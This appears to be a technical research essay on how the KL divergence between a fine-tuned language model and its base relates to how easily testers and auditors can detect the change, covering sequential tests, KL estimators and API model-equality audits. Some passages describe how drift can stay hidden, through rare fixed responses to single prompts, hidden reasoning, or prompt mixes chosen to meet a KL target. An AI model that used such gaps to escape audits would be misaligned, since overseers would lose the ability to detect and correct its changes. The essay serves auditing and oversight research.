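Best-of-n is easier to detect than the Gaussian shift because the evidence varies less from one response to the next. For best-of-1,000, the log-likelihood ratio of a winning response is at most 6.9 nats and has a standard deviation of about 1. Under the Gaussian shift, the standard deviation is 3.5, so a response from π can easily provide little evidence or even favor the base model.

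The difference comes from the shape of the reward distribution, not from the training objective. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that for single-token outputs, the best-of-n policy is exactly the policy that KL-constrained reinforcement learning would choose, provided the base policy's rewards have a ceiling and their probability falls off exponentially below it. The same objective with the same KL can therefore produce either the Gaussian shift or best-of-1,000, whose errors differ by a factor of ten.

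To run the best-of-n test, a tester needs the reward model and enough base responses to the same prompt to tell whether a response's rank is above or below 0.9931. Model probabilities aren't enough, because no network outputs π(y|x) for the best-of-n policy.

**A policy that mostly copies the base.** Suppose π behaves exactly like ρ 90% of the time and writes one specific sentence the other 10%. For every other response, the likelihood ratio is 0.9. If ρ writes the sentence with probability ε, the KL is approximately

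0.1 × log(0.1/ε) + 0.9 × log 0.9

The second term is −0.09. To reach 6 nats, log(0.1/ε) must be about 61, which makes ε about 3 × 10^−28. A specific 24-token sentence has roughly that probability if the base model assigns each token a probability of 7%.

The two policies differ only in how often they write the sentence, so on a single response the total variation distance is 0.1 and the average error is (1 − 0.1)/2 = 45%. The tester learns almost nothing until the sentence appears, and is then practically certain which policy wrote it. The sentence appears in one response out of ten, so the tester waits ten responses on average, thirteen times the minimum of 0.77. By then, the tester has collected about 60 nats on average, compared with the 4.6 needed.

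The stock-reply example from the opening section had the same average error at a KL of only half a nat. Making that reply much rarer under ρ raises the KL twelvefold but doesn't make π write it more often, so the tester still waits ten responses on average to see it. At half a nat, a single appearance is enough to reach the threshold of 100 if it comes within the first 13 responses.

The next table applies the sequential test with an α of 1% to all three policies.

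| Policy | KL(π‖ρ) | KL(ρ‖π) | Average error on one response | Chance that one response from π is enough | Average responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian shift | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.2% | 66% | 1.4 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 992 | 0.4% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 90% copy of the base | 6.0 | 0.11 | 45% | 10% | 10 |

In this comparison, KL(ρ‖π) ranks the policies correctly by error, while the usual figure, KL(π‖ρ), hardly separates them. For best-of-n, Mroueh's formula for KL(ρ‖π) is n − 1 − log n, which gives 992 nats for n = 1,000. A middling response from ρ would almost never be the best of 1,000, so seeing one nearly rules that policy out. For the policy that mostly copies ρ, a base response gives only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, of evidence against π. A developer who has both sets of probabilities can estimate KL(ρ‖π) by sampling from ρ instead of π.

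Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much optimization different methods have done. Based on these three policies, the same caution seems to apply to using KL to compare how visible the methods' effects are.

### What a small or a large KL guarantees

Small KLs do come with a guarantee. Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh states in one line, says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The average error on one response is therefore at least

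(1 − √(KL/2)) / 2

At 0.01 nats, this is 46%, so even the best test does little better than guessing. It falls to 39% at 0.1 nats and 15% at 1 nat. From 2 nats upward, the formula gives zero or less, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee extends to n independent responses with n·KL in place of KL, because their KLs add up. A tester therefore needs at least 1.62/KL responses to bring the average error down to 5%, which is 162 responses at a KL of 0.01. This minimum holds for every pair of policies with that KL.

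A large KL does not guarantee that the models are easy to tell apart. At 6 nats, the average error from one response can be arbitrarily close to 50%. If π writes its unusual text in only 1% of responses, the error is 49.5%, and the text takes 100 responses on average to appear. For the KL to be 6 nats, the text must be so improbable under the base model that it contributes about 600 nats when it appears. A specific passage of about 230 tokens would do this if the base model gave each token a 7% chance.

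The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality implies that the average error on one response is at least exp(−KL)/4, which is about 0.06% at 6 nats. A KL of 6 nats is therefore compatible with any average error from about that figure to almost 50%.

For a fixed batch of responses, statisticians have a better measure than KL. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, review the known result that, when both kinds of error matter equally, the necessary number of responses depends on the Hellinger divergence, up to constant factors. This divergence is

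1 − Σ √(π(y|x) ρ(y|x))

The sum measures the overlap between the policies. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no response in common. The overlap for n independent responses is the single-response overlap to the power n. At 6 nats, the single-response overlap is 0.22 for the Gaussian shift, 0.06 for best-of-1,000 and 0.95 for the policy that mostly copies ρ.

For an error below 10%, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the necessary number of responses as roughly one over the Hellinger divergence. The copying policy has a divergence of 0.051, so the estimate is about 20 responses, whereas an estimate based on KL would be a single response. The exact number is 16, because the average error after n responses is half of 0.9ⁿ.

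The count also depends on how likely drift was before the test. Pensia and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis never produces a certain outcome and the other occasionally does, which is nearly the case here. Suppose a tester of the copying policy thinks drift has a 1% chance and wants an overall error of 0.1%. The tester needs 22 responses without the unusual sentence, because 0.01 × 0.9^22 is just under 0.001. A tester who thinks drift has a 99% chance needs 66 for the same overall error, because overturning the initial belief takes much more evidence. The two policies are the same in both cases, so the count can't be determined from the divergence between them alone, in either direction.

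### When the best of n is a repeat

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n assumes that the responses in a best-of-n draw are all different. Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound when responses can repeat.

Their example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a higher reward for 1. The best of n draws is 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 2^−n. As n grows, the best-of-n policy approaches one that always answers 1, and its KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing and reaches 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The predicted test error is off by an even larger factor. A tester who sees a 1 has to guess that it came from the best-of-n policy, but the base model also outputs 1 half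 the time, so the average error is 25% instead of the predicted 0.4%.

For long responses, the correction is usually small. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base policy's most likely response. If that response has 24 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, δ is about one in 17 million, and the formula is at most 0.12 nats too high for best-of-1,000. The formula can be far too high for a yes-or-no question or a prompt with one very common answer.

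Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible responses with continuous, distinct rewards. Without those conditions, his expressions for KL and total variation become upper bounds, so the errors in the best-of-n table are the lowest possible, and repeated responses can only make detection harder. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the base policy's probability of the selected response. Their estimate never exceeds the original formula, and it stayed close to the true KL in their experiments.

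### How many base responses it takes to imitate π

Importance sampling can estimate how π behaves, for instance how often it apologizes, using only responses from ρ. It weights each response by π(y|x)/ρ(y|x), so responses more likely under π than under ρ count for more. If the policies are far apart, almost all the weight belongs to responses that ρ rarely produces, and a small sample will miss them. The number of samples needed for this estimate therefore grows with KL, even as detection gets easier.

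Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that an accurate estimate needs about e^KL draws from ρ, provided that the log-likelihood ratio of π's responses stays close to its average. A typical response from π is then about e^KL times as likely under π as under ρ, so the responses that make up most of π's output are only about one in e^KL of ρ's. A sample with far fewer draws probably contains none of them.

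Imitating π by sampling from ρ takes about e^KL draws, which is about 3 at 1 nat, 400 at 6 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. The minimum number of responses a test needs to detect the change falls as KL grows, from 4.6 at 1 nat to 0.46 at 10 nats. A statement that 6 nats "corresponds to 400 samples" is therefore about reproducing π from ρ's responses, not about how long a change would stay hidden.

Best-of-n gives a simple check of the formula e^KL. Drawing 1,000 responses from ρ and keeping the best produces exactly one response from the best-of-1,000 policy, and the formula gives 368 draws. For best-of-60,000, it gives about 22,000. Both figures are smaller than n by a factor of 2.7, which is good agreement for a rule that predicts only the order of magnitude.

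The rule is less precise when evidence varies more. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem says that with e^(KL+t) draws, the average error of the estimate is at most a constant times

e^(−t/4) + 2√P

where P is the probability that a response from π has a log-likelihood ratio above KL + t/2. Both terms must be small for the estimate to be reliable. For the Gaussian shift at 6 nats, the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of 3.5 nats, so a range of one standard deviation around the average runs from about 13 draws to 13,000. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the well-known threshold of e^KL, the only one in Chatterjee and Diaconis's abstract, is less precise than the theorems behind it.

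An older method chooses the number of draws from the variance of the weights, which gives about 163,000 draws for the Gaussian shift and 500 for best-of-1,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that this method often uses many more draws than a good estimate needs. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the gap to the fact that KL averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large ones. The variance can even be infinite when the KL is finite.

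That dampening is a weakness for the policy that mostly copies the base. Its KL of 6 nats averages responses that carry almost no evidence with a sentence that carries 61 nats, so no response is close to the average, and the condition in the theorem fails. Among 400 draws from ρ, every response will have a weight of 0.9. The sample perfectly reproduces the nine-tenths of π's behavior that copies the base, but it doesn't contain the sentence. On average, it would take ten draws from π to see the sentence once, and about 3 × 10^27 draws from ρ.

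## Counting KL by token, by response and by prompt

The calculations so far treat each response as one unit, whether it is a four-token film review or a proof of several thousand tokens. But training software computes KL token by token, and a published KL may refer to one token, one response or an average over many prompts. The same drift can appear as 6 nats per response in one log and 0.006 nats per token in another.

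### From next-token KLs to a response

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens:

log π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) = Σₜ log [π(yₜ|x, y₍<t₎) / ρ(yₜ|x, y₍<t₎)]

Here yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ is the text before it. The last token is the end-of-response marker, so where the response ends is also part of the evidence.

To get the KL, average this sum over responses from π. Take one position and hold the text before it fixed. Since π draws the next token, the average log ratio at that position is the KL between the two models' next-token distributions after that text. Then average over all the texts that π might have written up to that point, and add up the positions:

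KL(π‖ρ) = Σₜ average over y₍<t₎ from π of KL(π(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ ρ(·|x, y₍<t₎))

This is the chain rule for KL. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses it in the form that Malagutti and colleagues proved for language models in 2024.

The film example shows why the text must come from π. Suppose each response now has a second token, either a full stop or an exclamation mark. After *good*, the base policy chooses the exclamation mark half the time and the fine-tuned policy chooses it 80% of the time. After *fine* or *bad*, both choose it half the time. The first position contributes 0.498 nats, as before. The second contributes 0.193 nats after *good* and nothing otherwise. Since π writes *good* 60% of the time, the second position adds 0.6 × 0.193 = 0.116 nats on average, and the KL of the whole response is 0.614 nats. If the text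 came from ρ, which writes *good* only 20% of the time, the second position would appear to add 0.039 nats.

### Evidence per token and the observation window

Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats for 24-token continuations averages 0.25 nats per token. The next table shows how length affects each of these figures.

| Response length (tokens) | Nats per token if the response has 6 nats | Nats per response at 0.25 per token |
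|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 128 | 0.047 | 32 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 250 |

Evidence adds up over every token a tester sees. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the sequential test from the previous section needs at least 4.6 nats of evidence on average. At a steady 0.25 nats per token, that takes at least 18 tokens, which is shorter than one of Ziegler and colleagues' continuations. At 0.006 nats per token, it takes at least 768 tokens.

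A per-token KL therefore can't show how detectable a model is without an observation window, which is the number of responses the tester sees and their length. At 0.006 nats per token, 100 tokens carry 0.6 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality even the best test has an average error of at least 23%. A tester who reads 100,000 tokens collects about 600 nats.

Reasoning models make this window very large. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens, against 3,248 for the base model. Over 6,504 tokens, a drift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 6.5 nats. A developer who kept a total of 6 nats for such responses would allow 1/271 as much drift per token as Ziegler and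 colleagues did.

The chain rule also covers agents, which alternate between writing text and receiving input, such as the output of a command or a user's reply. Given the episode so far, this input has the same probability whichever policy wrote the preceding text, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio. The KL of the whole episode is therefore the expected sum of the per-token KLs over the tokens the model wrote. An agent that writes 20 turns of 300 tokens, at 0.006 nats per token, produces 36 nats per episode. The input still affects the KL indirectly, because it changes what the model writes next.

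If a service hides the model's reasoning and shows an outside tester only the final answer, the relevant KL is between the two policies' distributions over answers. By the data-processing inequality, this KL cannot exceed the KL of the full text, and it may be much smaller. If training changed the wording of the reasoning but not the distribution of answers, the answers would provide no evidence of which policy produced them.

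### What a training log records

Suppose a batch contains one response of 10 tokens and one of 990, and each response has a total log-likelihood ratio of 5 nats. Three reasonable ways of averaging these ratios give very different numbers.

| Calculation | Logged value |
|---|---|
| Add up the tokens of each response, then average over responses | 5 |
| Average over the tokens of each response, then average over responses | 0.25 |
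| Average over all 1,000 tokens in the batch | 0.01 |

The value of 5 estimates the KL per response. Multiplying the batch-wide average of 0.01 per token by the mean length of 500 tokens also gives 5. Multiplying 0.25 by the same length gives about 126, because the average that produced 0.25 gives each token of the short response 99 times the weight of a token of the long one. A log labelled "KL" may contain 5, 0.01 or 0.25.

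Whether the token ratios are summed or averaged also changes the penalty. Subtracting β times the *average* token ratio from the reward of a 500-token response is the same as subtracting β/500 times the sum, so a β of 0.05 on the average acts like a β of 0.0001 on the sum. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write the GRPO objective with the reward part divided by each response's length. If the code divides the penalty by length as well, the balance between reward and penalty within a response stays the same, but each token of a long response has less influence on the update. If it divides only one of them, the balance depends on the response's length. In their own experiments, Shah and colleagues normalized by the total number of tokens in the batch.

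When a log does record the average of the summed ratios, that number is the average test statistic. A batch of 512 responses at 6 nats each carries about 3,072 nats of evidence that π rather than ρ wrote it, over 600 times what the sequential test needs. Under the Gaussian shift from the previous section, the standard deviation of this total would be only about 78 nats. Even a KL of 0.01 nats per response would give the batch about 5 nats. If the evidence is roughly Gaussian, the average error is then between 5% and 6%. Anyone with the developer's data could therefore use one batch to detect a drift several hundred times smaller than the usual target.

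### Three estimators of the same KL

Many training programs do not log the plain log-likelihood ratio. They use one of two substitutes that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described along with it. With r = ρ(y|x)/π(y|x) and y sampled from π, the three estimators are

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-likelihood ratio itself, which can be negative and tends to vary a lot. k2 is never negative, and its average is close to the KL when the policies are close. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Since r averages 1 over responses from π, the addition leaves the average unchanged, and since log r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative.

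The original one-word film example gives these values:

| Response | Probability under π | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 1/3 | +1.099 | 0.604 | 0.432 |
| fine | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | 0.1 | 5 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average under π | | | 0.498 | 0.492 | 0.498 |

The response *bad* favors the base policy, so its k1 is negative, but its k3 is the highest of the three responses. The sum of k3 values therefore doesn't measure the evidence for one policy over the other, because it rises whichever policy the responses favor. This is harmless when measuring distance, but testing requires k1.

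Schulman compared the estimators on two bell curves of equal width. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.42 times the KL. k2 was off by 0.2% on average. At 0.5 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was twice the KL and that of k3 was 1.7 times the KL. k2 overestimated the KL by 25% on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better.

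That conclusion does not hold for the KL of whole responses. For the same bell curves, the variance of k3 is e^(2·KL) − 1 − 2·KL, which reproduces both of Schulman's figures. At 6 nats, k3 has a standard deviation of about 403 nats, compared with 3.5 for k1. Almost every sample is then close to or below the true value, but a very rare one is enormous. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also disputes k3's reputation, pointing out that its variance can be infinite when the tails of the two distributions differ.

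Amini and colleagues saw the problem in a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews. They trained it towards positive reviews with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They then drew 4,000 responses for each of 512 prompts and found a KL of 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the plain k1 estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, while k3 computed on whole responses had one of 2.54. The k3 estimate also averaged only 6.28 nats, which they attribute to numerical instability. The trouble came from occasional negative reviews, which the original model was far more likely to write than the trained one.

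If the 0.16 is the spread of an average over 512 responses, the evidence from a single response has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats. The Gaussian shift at 6 nats has nearly the same standard deviation, so that idealized case may be a fair guide to how much the evidence from a sentiment-tuned model varies.

k3 works well when the KL is small, as it mostly is at a single token, so programs usually compute k3 for each token and add up the results. By the chain rule, the sum still has the right average. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function for this calculation, the result is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the policy itself. On any other text, it measures some divergence between the models, but not the KL in either direction.

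Amini and colleagues propose a better estimate that follows from the chain rule. At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so software can calculate the next-token KL exactly instead of estimating it from the one token drawn. In the two-token film example, the value for the first position would always be 0.498 nats, and the value for the second would be 0.193 nats if the first word was *good* and zero otherwise. The only remaining randomness is in which text π writes. The estimate is never negative, its variance is never higher than k1's, and in the GPT-2 experiment it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 nats.

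The improvement also helped in training. Five runs with the exact next-token KL reached similar rewards and KLs, while five with the usual estimate varied widely. Amini and colleagues then trained 18 models with each method at coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, and picked out those that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The exact method produced 76% of them, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. Noise in a KL estimate can therefore waste part of a KL budget, as well as make the log harder to read.

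### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Developers can apply the penalty by subtracting the KL estimate from a response's reward and treating it as a fixed number, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Alternatively, they can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and let the software differentiate it. An estimator with the right average can then still push the model in the wrong direction, because training uses the estimator's gradient.

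The gradient of KL(π‖ρ) is the average over responses from π of

log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) × ∇log π(y|x)

where ∇log π(y|x) is the change to the model's parameters that raises the probability of y fastest. Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly this average. Putting k1 in the loss gives the average of ∇log π(y|x) alone. That average is always zero, since raising the probability of every response at once is impossible. The log may show a correct KL while the penalty does nothing except add noise.

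Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss gives the same gradient as k1 in the reward, provided the responses come from the current policy. Differentiating k2, which is (log r)²/2, produces the required factor log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)). With k3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, this factor becomes 1 − ρ(y|x)/π(y|x). The two factors are nearly equal only when the policies are close. For an output 400 times as likely under π as under ρ, the correct factor is about 6 and k3's is just under 1. For an output 400 times as likely under ρ as under π, the correct factor is about −6 and k3's is −399.

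The penalty in GRPO therefore pulls only weakly on outputs that the model has learned to overuse, and very strongly on those it has almost stopped producing. Shah and colleagues identify it as the gradient of the opposite KL, KL(ρ‖π), calculated token by token. The difference matters to a tester because the mostly copying policy in the previous section had a KL(π‖ρ) of 6 nats but a KL(ρ‖π) of only 0.11, so a penalty on KL(ρ‖π) would hardly have restrained it.

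Shah and colleagues tested how much placement matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Correct gradient? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No, zero on average | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
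| k3 in the loss | No, approximates the opposite KL | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. With Qwen and a β of 0.05, it scored 64.0% against 61.3% on a mathematics test, and 50.8% against 42.9% on college physics, which was not in the training data. Adding the penalty to both the reward and the loss makes the gradient correct for any estimator, and this also beat k3 in the loss. Both stable versions remained stable when the training data came from older copies of the policy, whereas training without a penalty became unstable.

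These comparisons hold β fixed but let the KL vary. The two stable versions pull toward the base model with different strength on the same text, so models trained with equal β may have drifted from it by different amounts. The results are therefore good evidence about which code trains better models, but weaker evidence about which trains better models at a given KL.

### Where in a response the KL falls

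Early measurements suggested that most of the KL falls on a few tokens, which would let a tester read those and skip the rest. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its top-ranked token, and checked how the pretrained Llama-2 ranked each token given the same preceding text. The pretrained model's first choice was the same for 77.7% of tokens, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens ranked lower than third. Many of these set the tone or structure of the answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The next-token KL also fell as the response went on.

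*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found a sharper version of this pattern for safety training. Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the pretrained model to begin with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The next-token KL along harmful answers was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

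Both measurements compare a chat model with a model fresh from pretraining, so they include supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and neither is a KL budget in the sense used here. Qi and colleagues also measured next-token KL along answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5. The safety-trained model would almost never write such answers, so the next-token KLs along them do not add up to the KL of its responses.

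*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) measures the KL from reinforcement learning alone, on text the trained model generated. It found that the KL peaks in the first two tokens and stays small afterwards. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of one favored opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and of another from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Forcing the Olmo model from before reinforcement learning to begin with "Okay" on a new paragraph raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the trained model's 75%.

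A tester who only checked whether a response begins with the favored opening would gain 0.68 nats per response on average for Olmo and 1.2 for Qwen. The average error from a single opening would be about 25% for Olmo and 23% for Qwen. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the sequential test would need at least seven openings on average for Olmo and four for Qwen.

Even when KL peaks at the start of a response, most of the total can come from later tokens. If the opening contributes 1 nat and the next 6,000 tokens contribute 0.001 nats each, those later tokens provide six times as much evidence as the opening, though they would look like zero on a plot of KL by position.

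Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that later tokens can matter more than the opening word for accuracy. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gained from training. Forcing only the opening word "Alright" recovered 35%. Responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 positions per response. At 0.1 nats each, these would total 25 nats, although some of the disagreements may be near-ties that carry much less.

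This kind of drift is visible even without token probabilities. In 16 responses to the same problem, Zhang and colleagues' trained model used an average of 3.2 distinct openings, while the base model used 15.6. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

Two other studies also found that reinforcement learning changes few positions, but their measures cannot be converted into nats. *The Imitation Game*, published in 2026, applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to a model trained with GRPO. The base model's first choice matched the trained model's at 95.1% of positions, and only 0.2% of tokens ranked lower than third in the base model. For supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 78.9% and 5.5%. Rankings can stay the same even when probabilities change a lot. For example, if training raises the top token's probability from 51%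 to 99%, its rank does not change, but the position contributes about 0.62 nats.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the base and fine-tuned models' next-token distributions with their average. On competition problems, it was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% for one trained under tighter constraints. On average, it was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly at the end, but individual responses had high values scattered throughout. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, so it can be nearly the same for a token that carries 60 nats of evidence as for one that carries 3.

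Training can also deliberately spread the change across the whole response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, partly in response to Qi and colleagues' finding. The KL from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts, including the final answer, but very low throughout responses to general prompts.

### Averaging over prompts

The chain rule also covers prompts if we treat the prompt as the first part of the text. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the prompt provides no evidence. The usual average of KL over prompts is therefore the expected evidence per response for a tester who draws prompts from the same set.

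A tester who chooses the prompts can sometimes tell the two models apart easily even when the average KL is small. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer one question with a fixed 24-token sentence, and the base model would give each of those tokens a probability of about 8%. The KL on that prompt is about 60 nats. If it is one of a thousand equally common prompts and the model's responses to the others are unchanged, the average KL is 0.06 nats.

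With random prompts and a false alarm rate of 1%, the minimum is 77 responses. As with the mostly copying policy, the actual wait is much longer, at 1,000 responses on average. If the tester asks the right question, one response is enough, because the fine-tuned model always gives the fixed sentence and the base model practically never does.

The change would barely show up in a training log. About 60% of random 512-prompt batches don't include the affected question, and the logged KL for those batches is zero. When the question appears once, the batch average is 0.12 nats, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

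The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model like the one in *SAVeR²* has a KL of 40 nats on safety prompts and 0.1 on all others. If 1% of prompts concern safety, the average is 0.5 nats. If half of them do, the same model averages 20 nats. A developer can therefore meet a KL target by changing the prompts used to measure KL during training.

Developers already compute a KL for each prompt before they average, so they could publish the highest values along with the mean. In the fixed-sentence example, they would report a maximum of 60 nats alongside the mean of 0.06, if the affected question was among the prompts they measured.

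## What auditors detect in practice

The ideal likelihood-ratio test needs both policies' probabilities for every response, which outside auditors seldom have. Most reach a model through an API and want to know whether the provider has changed the model behind it. The number of outputs they need depends on the KL, and also on what the API returns and which prompts they send.

### Text alone

An auditor who sees only text can collect responses from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, then test whether both sets come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test on a simple measure of similarity: the number of positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If the API serves the trusted model, its responses should resemble the trusted ones as much as the trusted ones resemble each other. The test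 statistic is

(average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

This estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. The researchers drew both sets from the trusted model 1,000 times to learn how large the distance gets by chance.

In the film example, two responses from ρ match 38% of the time, two from π match 46% of the time, and one from each matches 26% of the time. The distance is therefore 0.38 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.32. Squaring the difference in probability for each word and adding the squares also gives 0.16 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.32. The test thus depends on differences between token probabilities, whereas KL depends on their ratios. The policy that copies the base 90% of the time has a KL of 6 nats, but its distance is only about 0.01 at each token position.

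In the main experiments, the auditor used 25 prompts to have the model continue short Wikipedia passages in five languages. The auditor collected ten responses of up to 50 tokens per prompt and accepted a false alarm rate of 5%. The changed models were quantized or watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save money, and watermarking biases the choice of tokens so that the provider can recognize its own text. The test's median power (one minus the miss rate) was 77.4%. Power was much lower for models that differed only in using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

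If the total log-likelihood ratio is roughly Gaussian, the ideal tester would need about 2.9 nats of evidence to match the text-only auditor's 77.4% power at a false alarm rate of 5%. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of 0.10 to 0.16 nats per token between a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its 4-bit copies, so the ideal tester would have 2.9 nats after 18 to 28 tokens. The text-only auditor read up to 12,500 tokens from each model. The gap is much smaller for 8-bit copies, which differed by 0.0004 to 0.002 nats per token, because the ideal tester would need between 1,600 and 6,400 tokens. These comparisons are rough because the models and texts differ, and because 77.4% is a median over several kinds of change.

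The text-only auditor needs more data because it has to learn from samples what the ideal tester already knows. Its power also depends heavily on how it measures similarity between responses. A test that counts only identical responses can detect any change if the sample is large enough, but two 50-token responses are almost never identical, so a small sample may contain no matches. A test that compares responses position by position lost less power as responses grew longer.

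Gao, Liang and Guestrin also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. This held whether the examples were Wikipedia text, like the test prompts, or computer code. The researchers conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text. If so, an auditor may not need to guess what a model was trained on. However, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers did not report its KL, so the result can't be compared with 6-nat targets.

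In a field test in the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models served by one provider. They lowered the false alarm rate to 1% and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. One provider's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test can't tell whether quantization, fine-tuning or a faulty setting caused a difference.

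### Scores of behavior

A regulator may not mind if a model's wording changes, as long as the model does not become more toxic. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send each prompt to both the original and the current model, and a scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1. Their test is a betting game like the one for the ideal tester, except that the gambler does not know the likelihood ratio and has to learn what to bet on.

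Each prompt multiplies the gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, by

1 + f(b) − f(b′)

where b is the original model's score, b′ is the current model's score, and f is a small neural network. The program trains f on earlier prompts to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, f(b) and f(b′) have the same average, so the game is fair and Ville's inequality again keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. An extra setting allows the auditor to tolerate small shifts.

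The values of f must stay between −1/2 and 1/2, which keeps the wealth positive but also prevents any single prompt from doubling it. Each prompt therefore adds less than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of evidence, however extreme the response. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the wealth must reach 20, which takes at least five prompts.

Suppose the one unusual sentence from the policy that mostly copies the base scores 1 for toxicity and everything else scores 0. The ideal tester stops when the sentence first appears, after ten responses on average. The betting test can't stop until the sentence has appeared five times, which takes 50 prompts on average even if f is perfect from the start.

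Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during training. Using toxicity scores and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, to detect versions further from the original. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

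The test also detected unintended side effects. The researchers trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks that had little to do with toxicity, and its average toxicity rose every time. With 4,000 prompts and almost no tolerance for change, the test detected all five changes. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was further from the original than a version other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less.

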